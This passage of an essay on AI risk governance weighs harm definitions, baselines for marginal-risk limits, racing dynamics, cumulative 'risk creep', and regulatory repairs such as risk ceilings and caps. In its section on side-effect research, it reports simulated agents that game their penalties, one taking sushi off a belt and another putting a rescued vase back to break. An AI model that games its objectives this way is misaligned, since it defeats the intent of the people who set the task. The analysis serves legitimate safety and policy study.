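Philosophers meet the same problem when they define harm. On the most common definition, an action harms you if you would have been better off without it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives a counterexample. A military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have attacked it and killed everyone there. The refugees would have died anyway, so by the common definition the bombing didn't harm them, which is hard to accept.

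Their solution is to keep some facts as they actually were while changing the action. The rebels killed nobody, because the drone struck first. If we keep that fact and remove the bombing, the refugees live, so the bombing caused their deaths. Beckers and colleagues also require the outcome to be worse than a default level of wellbeing, because otherwise anyone who decided against giving you a present would have harmed you.

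By this reasoning, a company whose system caused a catastrophe couldn't excuse itself by pointing to a rival whose system would have done the same a month later. That seems right as a judgement of blame, but people also need probabilities to choose between actions beforehand. The same researchers add these in a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022).

Beckers and colleagues' definition can also assign too much blame. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe an officer who doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier. An enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier, but if the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. The definition lets us imagine a rescue attempt in which the second sharpshooter still doesn't fire, so the officer's inaction counts as harm even though a real attempt could not have worked. In the same way, a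 government's failure to propose a treaty might count as harm even if its rivals would certainly have broken the treaty.

Richens and colleagues instead measure harm against a default action, which anyone making the calculation has to state. They compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover by themselves. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, but doctors prefer the first because it never kills anybody who would have lived without it. The expected harm of a treatment is

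$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;U_{\text{default}}-U_{\text{actual}})\big]$$

where $U$ is 1 if the patient lives and 0 if the patient dies. With no treatment as the default, the expected harm is 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered.

Marginal risk, like the survival rate, doesn't show this difference. Suppose a pandemic has a 5% chance of killing everyone. A superintelligence would remove that danger, but would itself have an independent 5% chance of killing everyone. Its marginal risk is zero. Yet launching it would have a 4.75% chance of killing people who would otherwise have survived, and an equal chance of saving people who would otherwise have died. Richens and colleagues let a decision-maker give harm extra weight, and any extra weight would count against this launch. But survival statistics alone can't show who would have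 lived without the treatment, so estimating harm requires a causal model. The model for a superintelligence would be far more speculative than the model for a drug.

Using a default action as the baseline can also hide harm. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who prescribes the standard medicine to a patient who then has a rare, severe reaction. They object that the natural default is to prescribe that same medicine, so the calculation shows no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the right default here is no treatment. If AI regulators used normal industry practice as the default, a company that followed it would cause no harm by definition, however dangerous the practice was.

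Some developers say they are building dangerous systems to keep a more reckless rival from winning. Richens and colleagues discuss two similar cases. In one, a thief steals a dollar from a man, which prevents another thief from stealing two. In the other, a woman shoots a captive to spare him from being tortured to death. Both victims end up better off than they would have been, but most people think only the thief did harm. Richens and colleagues distinguish an action's direct harm from its total harm, which includes its effect on what others do. They think total harm is the relevant measure for the shooting, because the woman shot the captive to prevent the torture. A developer's defence is therefore stronger if stopping a rival really is its reason for building the system. Even then, its defence is weaker than the woman's, because she knows what the torturer is about to do and the developer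 is less certain about its rival.

Beckers and colleagues give another example, in which such a defence can leave out an option. A self-driving car will hit a stationary car in eight seconds. Its driver would need ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures him. The manufacturer compares this with the worse crash that would have happened if the car had done nothing. The driver replies that he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. Their analysis doesn't settle who is right, but it shows that the two sides disagree about whether alerting the driver should count as an option. Developers who compare their own system only with a rival's are arguing as the manufacturer does, while their critics say that an agreement between developers is a third option. That criticism holds only if an agreement was really possible.

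### What a robot should compare itself with

Computer scientists have also needed baselines to stop AI agents from causing unwanted side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, trained simple agents in small simulated worlds. At each step, an agent received

$$\text{reward for the task}-\beta\times\text{distance from the baseline}$$

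where a larger $\beta$ means a larger penalty for changing the world. They tried three baselines.

The *starting state* baseline penalises any difference from the world the agent started in. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The person eating the sushi would be an irreversible change, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. A rule that compared total risk with its level in 2023 would have a similar fault, because it would hold each company responsible for changes made by everyone else, and a company could improve its score by obstructing other people.

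The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, so the agent has no reason to touch the sushi. In another simulation, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off a conveyor belt and break. After collecting the reward, it puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase is broken in the baseline. A company could do something similar if regulators compared the world with one in which the company had never existed. It could reduce the risk of a pandemic by one percentage point, then release a system that added a point of risk elsewhere, and report no change.

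*Stepwise inaction* compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which removes both incentives. But in its simplest form it misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole when the comparison is made, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Similarly, a company might publish a model that helps somebody else build a far more dangerous one a year later. By then, the dangerous model is part of the baseline for the company's next release. Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing more after each action, and comparing that with what would have happened without the action.

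Their best-performing agents combined this baseline with a measure of how many future possibilities an action closes off. They don't claim to have fully solved the problem. One remaining difficulty is that doing nothing can be dangerous. A motorist who does nothing for ten seconds will probably crash, so ordinary driving looks very beneficial to everyone nearby by comparison. An AI company that runs security software for thousands of hospitals would look just as helpful if the baseline were suddenly switching it all off. For a new version of that software, the sensible baseline is continued use of the old one.

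### What a limit on added risk has to state

A safety specification that limits added risk therefore has to define the baseline as carefully as it defines the system. "This system adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk" is too vague to check. A usable version might compare releasing the system with a world in which the company keeps its present models and every other developer keeps the models and safeguards it has on a stated date. It would also give a period, such as ten years, so that delayed effects count, and state whether catastrophes the system prevents can offset those it causes.

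The specification must also make clear whether the new system replaces an existing one or joins it. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, define marginal risk for a system that replaces an existing one, and they assume that people already accept the existing system's risk. This suits their example of an office where an AI replaces one of two people who assess applications. A new frontier model usually joins its rivals on the market, so their risk remains, and the fact that people live with that risk doesn't show that it is acceptable. *MARIA* also recommends reporting the difference against each declared baseline. A company that did this for the invented chatbot would have to publish the four-point result next to the zero.

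Guaranteed safe AI, which relies on certificates, would need a more complicated world model for this kind of limit. The model would have to describe the baseline world too, including what rivals do in it. To certify that the added risk is at most $\delta$, the verifier needs an upper bound on the risk with the system and a lower bound on the risk without it:

$$P^{\max}_{\text{deployed}}-P^{\min}_{\text{baseline}}\le\delta$$

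If the risk is between 2% and 6% with the system and between 1% and 5% without it, the middle estimates differ by only one percentage point, but the system could add up to five. Researchers can lower that limit where the same uncertainty affects the risk both with and without the system, such as uncertainty about how many terrorist groups exist, but not where the uncertainty is about what a rival will do.

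Because developers gain by overestimating the baseline, a regulator could subtract only as much as they can support with evidence. If a developer has no good evidence, the regulator would subtract nothing, and the limit would apply to absolute risk.

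## Whether relative limits let total risk keep rising

A relative limit restricts how far a system's risk may exceed some other risk, so the limit rises when that other risk does. Total risk could therefore climb for years without anyone breaking the rules, even if a regulator settles on a baseline and every developer measures its added risk honestly. How serious this is depends on which risk the limit is tied to.

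### When the least careful developer sets the standard

If companies may judge their own risk against their rivals' risk, one careless company can loosen the rules for all of them. Williams and colleagues call this a "race to the bottom". When one company drops its safeguards, the others fear losing business to it, and they can use the comparison as an excuse to drop theirs.

Suppose five developers each run a system with an independent 0.1% yearly chance of escaping control and causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 0.5% a year. If one developer abandons its safeguards and its risk rises to 1%, the total becomes 1.4%. If the other four then do the same, the total becomes 4.9%, with most of the increase coming from those four.

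If developers match their rivals' carelessness, total risk stops rising once everyone is as careless as the worst developer. It rises again only if someone becomes more careless than that or builds something more dangerous.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's previous choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. This supports the idea that competition itself makes people take risks. But participants in a simple game don't face regulators, lawsuits or their own deaths, so the experiment is weak evidence about how far real companies would go.

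A race might also stop by itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes an economic model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of a disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high enough. Slowing down together is harder if they can hide what their systems can do. The model gives a reason to doubt that risk would rise without limit, but firms might stop racing only at a level of risk far above what the public would accept.

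### How small steps add up

Total risk can rise even if nobody weakens any safeguards. Each new model adds a little risk but stays within its limit, then becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls it "risk creep". The Forum represents AI companies, so the worry isn't confined to their critics.

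Suppose a regulator lets each release add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of catastrophe, compared with the models already available. If five developers each release four models a year, the yearly risk can rise by 2 points every year. Starting from zero, it could reach 10% a year after five years and 20% after ten. By then the chance that a catastrophe had already happened would be about 63%, although every release had met the limit.

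A stricter limit per release might not help much. In *Marginal risk is BS*, the AI researcher David Krueger points out that a developer can progress just as fast by making smaller changes in each release. A company whose next model would add a whole percentage point of risk could instead release ten successive versions that add 0.1 points each. It would end up with the same model without ever exceeding the limit. Krueger adds that the total increase also grows with the number of developers. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, it rises by 10%.

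Risk grows even faster if the limit is a percentage of the existing risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Berkeley researchers, warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily make overall risk grow exponentially. If each release may increase the risk by 5%, twenty releases a year could multiply it by about 2.7 in one year and by about 130 in five. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would then reach about 1.3% after five years.

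These sums are upper bounds. Krueger acknowledges that simple addition overstates the danger when either of two systems would be enough to kill everyone, or when all the systems share the same flaw. Companies also withdraw old models, and defences against misuse may improve. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a downloadable model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. That is plausible for a tenth chatbot that helps attackers no more than the first nine, but much less so for models that can do new things, which leading developers are trying to build. If such a model is downloadable, its developer can't recall it, so the added risk may be permanent.

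### When AI raises its own limit

Limits that weigh AI against other dangers have a different problem. In the model of when to launch a superintelligence, the break-even risk is

$$q^*=\frac{d}{d+k}$$

where $d$ is the yearly hazard from everything except the new system and $k$ is the rate at which safety research reduces the new system's risk. "Everything except the new system" includes the AI systems that rivals have already built. The table keeps $k$ at 0.1 and the hazard from war and engineered disease at 0.1% a year.

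| Yearly hazard from rivals' AI | Break-even risk for the next system |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 50% |

The more dangerous AI becomes, the more danger the formula permits from the next system. A series of small steps can also raise the amount permitted. In the example with twenty releases a year, the permitted releases would add 2 points to $d$ in the first year and raise the break-even risk from 1% to 17%.

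The higher limits apply only if the new system would stop the rivals' systems from causing harm. If those systems still posed a 5% hazard after a successful launch, the launch would remove only about a fiftieth of the danger. The formula for partial success then gives a limit of about 0.7%, lower than the limit without rivals. A developer who uses rivals to justify taking a larger risk therefore has to explain how its system would prevent that harm.

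Two developers can also each use the risk from the other to justify launching. Suppose each has a system with a 30% risk of killing everyone, and safety research reduces that risk by 10% a year. Each thinks the other has a one in six chance of launching in any given year, so each counts the other as a 5% yearly risk (a sixth of 30%). This gives each a break-even risk of 34%, and since its own system's risk is lower, each launches at once. If both had instead waited about 34 years, until the risk was down to 1%, the total risk including war and disease would have been about 4%.

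However, the developers have made a mistake, because they count a rival's launch only as a danger. In this model, a successful launch ends the danger whoever makes it. Going first therefore helps only if the rival's system is more dangerous than one's own. Let $p$ be the yearly chance that the rival launches, and $r$ the risk from its system. The corrected limit is

$$q^*=\frac{d+pr}{d+p+k}$$

where $d$ now covers only war and disease. With $r$ at 30%, the limit is 19%, so both developers should wait.

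Both companies will still launch if each thinks the other is more reckless. If each believes its own system has a 30% risk and its rival's has a 60% risk, the limit rises to 38%. At least one of them must be wrong, but the mistake is easy to make because a company knows more about its own safeguards than about its rival's.

A limit based on the deaths that AI could prevent can have the same feedback. In Bostrom's formula for the lifespans of people alive today, adding a 5% yearly chance of death from rivals' AI raises the acceptable risk from 19% to about 42%. The proportional increase is smaller because ordinary deaths already make the limit high. If the calculation excludes deaths from AI, the limit should fall as medicine improves.

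A limit tied to the natural extinction rate avoids the feedback, because AI companies can't make asteroids or supervolcanoes more common. A limit set at a hundredth of the natural rate stays at one in 100 million per year however many dangerous systems exist. A regulator should use the long-run historical rate, so that the limit doesn't rise if AI makes people more vulnerable to natural disasters.

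A natural-rate limit has to cover all AI systems together, because small increases can still add up if it applies to each system separately. Twenty systems a year, each permanently adding a hazard of one hundredth of the natural rate, would together match the natural rate after five years and halve humanity's expected survival time.

### What defenders of relative limits can say

A rule that ignores the risk from rivals' systems doesn't remove that risk. If those systems created a 5% risk of catastrophe each year, and a new system with a 20% risk would reliably end it, launching the new system a year later would be more dangerous than launching it now. If such a rule forbade the launch, it would make a catastrophe more likely.

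A company that shows restraint may also achieve little if it falls behind. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a standard fixed in the past could handicap a developer whose competitors use weaker safeguards, and that companies may be unable to keep to it without industry-wide or international standards.

Both replies are good advice for a company that can't influence its rivals. They are a much weaker defence of relative limits as a general rule, because the rule affects how dangerous the rivals become. Krueger says he is criticising the institutionalisation of marginal risk, not individuals' reasons for their work, and his argument is strongest when read that way.

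By the same distinction, a regulator should count the risk from rivals as background risk only to the extent that it cannot reduce that risk. An American regulator might reasonably count some of the risk from Chinese systems, but it has little justification for counting the risk from companies in California.

### Which repairs would stop the rise

Several changes could keep some form of comparison while limiting the total. They differ a great deal in how much they would achieve.

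| Repair | Would it stop the accumulation? | Who would have to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| A baseline frozen at a date | Only if all developers' systems count together | A body that sets one baseline for every company |
| A cap on the cumulative total | Yes | A regulator that can add up everyone's risk and shut systems down |
| A limit on the rate of increase | No, it would only slow it | A regulator that measures the industry's risk repeatedly |
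| A fixed ceiling plus a marginal test | Yes, for the yearly risk | A regulator that can estimate the total and refuse releases |
| Safeguards stricter than a rival's | No | Companies, with outsiders checking both sets of safeguards |
| Disclosure of absolute risk | No, but people could see it happening | Companies and independent auditors |

With a *frozen baseline*, the regulator compares every new system with the world at a stated date, such as 2023, so a company can't get around the limit by taking smaller steps. If a system may add at most one percentage point to the 2023 risk, a company that raises its risk by 0.1 points at a time has to stop after ten steps. But five companies with independent risks could each add a full point, for a total of about five. To prevent that, the regulator has to compare the combined risk from all the systems with the 2023 risk.

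For misuse, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) separates the harm people would cause without AI from the additional harm that AI enables, and looks for a limit that could apply across companies. A baseline fixed at one date would become less realistic every year, because threats change for reasons unrelated to AI.

A *cumulative cap* limits the total probability that AI ever causes a catastrophe. The five developers in the earlier example would reach a cap of 1% in about a year. The regulator would have to act before then, because the systems already in use keep creating risk even if nobody releases another. It would need the power to withdraw those systems, but models that people have already downloaded can't be withdrawn.

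Krueger suggests that a developer acting alone could have a limit on how fast risk increases, though he hasn't seen anyone propose one. Such a limit would stop companies from benefiting by taking smaller steps. But if the whole industry is allowed to raise the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points each year, that risk still reaches 1% after ten years and 5% after fifty. The chance of a catastrophe within those fifty years would be about 71%.

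A stricter approach is to limit the risk itself. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, gives the example of a rule that each company must incur less than 1% existential risk per month, as judged by independent assessors. Such a limit doesn't rise when rivals become more dangerous. But 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year, as Gan (2026) calculates in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Five companies at that limit, with independent risks, would create a 45% risk in a year.

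A low monthly risk can add up to more total risk than a high one if it lasts much longer. Gan models a developer that slows down whenever it would exceed a monthly ceiling. His scenario starts from a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed, a figure based on an example from the AI Futures Project. If safety research is half as productive as he assumes, and the full-speed risk stays at 75%, the ceiling raises the total risk by 6.6 percentage points. If the weaker research also makes full speed more dangerous, the ceiling lowers the total risk by 5.4 points. A monthly ceiling is therefore an incomplete safeguard unless the regulator also limits the total risk over the whole period.

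Combining a *fixed ceiling with a marginal test* is probably the most practical repair that would stop the yearly risk from rising. If $C$ is the ceiling on total yearly risk, $R$ is the current total and $\delta$ is the most that any one release may add, the allowance for the next release is

$$\min(\delta,\;C-R)$$

With the ceiling $C$ at 1% and $\delta$ at 0.1 points, the developers in the earlier example could make ten releases. After that, a new system would have to replace one that was at least as dangerous. The regulator could make an exception for a system that clearly lowers the total, so that the rule wouldn't forbid the safer choice. If the total is already above the ceiling, as many estimates imply, only systems that lower it would pass. Even if the total stayed at the ceiling, the risk would add up over the years, so the ceiling would have to be low or temporary.

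*Staying stricter than a rival*, as OpenAI promised, stops companies from undercutting each other. But the promise concerns safeguards, so a company can keep it and still add risk by releasing a more capable model. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a looser version, in which developers share information about their safeguards and stay at least as strict as the "current ecosystem baseline". If that baseline is the average, matching it could steadily weaken safeguards. Suppose four companies block 99% of dangerous requests and a fifth blocks none. The average is about 79%. If the four careful companies drop to 79%, the average falls to 63%, and if they match it again, it falls to 51%. After ten rounds, they would block only about 11%.

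*Disclosure* addresses the boiling-frog problem to the extent that it comes from nobody noticing the total risk rise. If companies had to publish the absolute risk from their systems every year, a government could see the total rising and step in, though disclosure alone wouldn't oblige anyone to act. The government would have to add up the figures itself, since five separate reports of a 1% risk may each look tolerable.

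### Who could enforce a total

No company can enforce a limit on total risk, because it can't inspect its rivals or stop them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, concludes that voluntary action by developers is insufficient. The experts gave governments, regulators and standards bodies primary responsibility alongside developers for nearly all the risks the survey covered.

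In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) compares present AI rules with those for banks before the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators checked individual banks but neglected risks building up across the whole system. He proposes that developers tell a public coordinator about the models they use internally. The coordinator would require stronger safeguards when AI abilities advance quickly across the industry, much as bank regulators require banks to hold more capital when lending grows too fast.

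Mehta's plan would probably slow the accumulation of risk, but it doesn't cap the total. Its estimate of how much damage a model could do also depends on other models. Mehta multiplies the computing power used to train the model by scores for its autonomy and reach, both relative to the highest level in the industry. If a rival released a system twice as autonomous as the leading model, the older model's autonomy score would halve, although it would be as dangerous as before. The coordinator could avoid this by measuring autonomy on a fixed scale.

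Mehta suggests two American agencies for the job, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the government's AI testing centre, but neither has the power to require reports of AI incidents or enforce a response. The AI Futures Project's best guess at the ideal system is a risk limit with independent assessors, though it says this would take more preparation than simpler rules and might be hard to carry out competently. One reason, Gan points out, is that enforcing a risk ceiling requires estimating the risk itself, whereas enforcing a rule about how companies divide their computing power requires only knowing what they use it for.

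A national regulator also has to decide whether its ceiling on risk includes foreign systems. If it does, a reckless foreign developer could use up the whole allowance and force every domestic company to stop. If it doesn't, total risk worldwide can keep rising. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped advancing. The leading country could therefore keep a strict cap alone for about a year without losing its lead, but a lasting limit on worldwide risk would need an agreement between governments.
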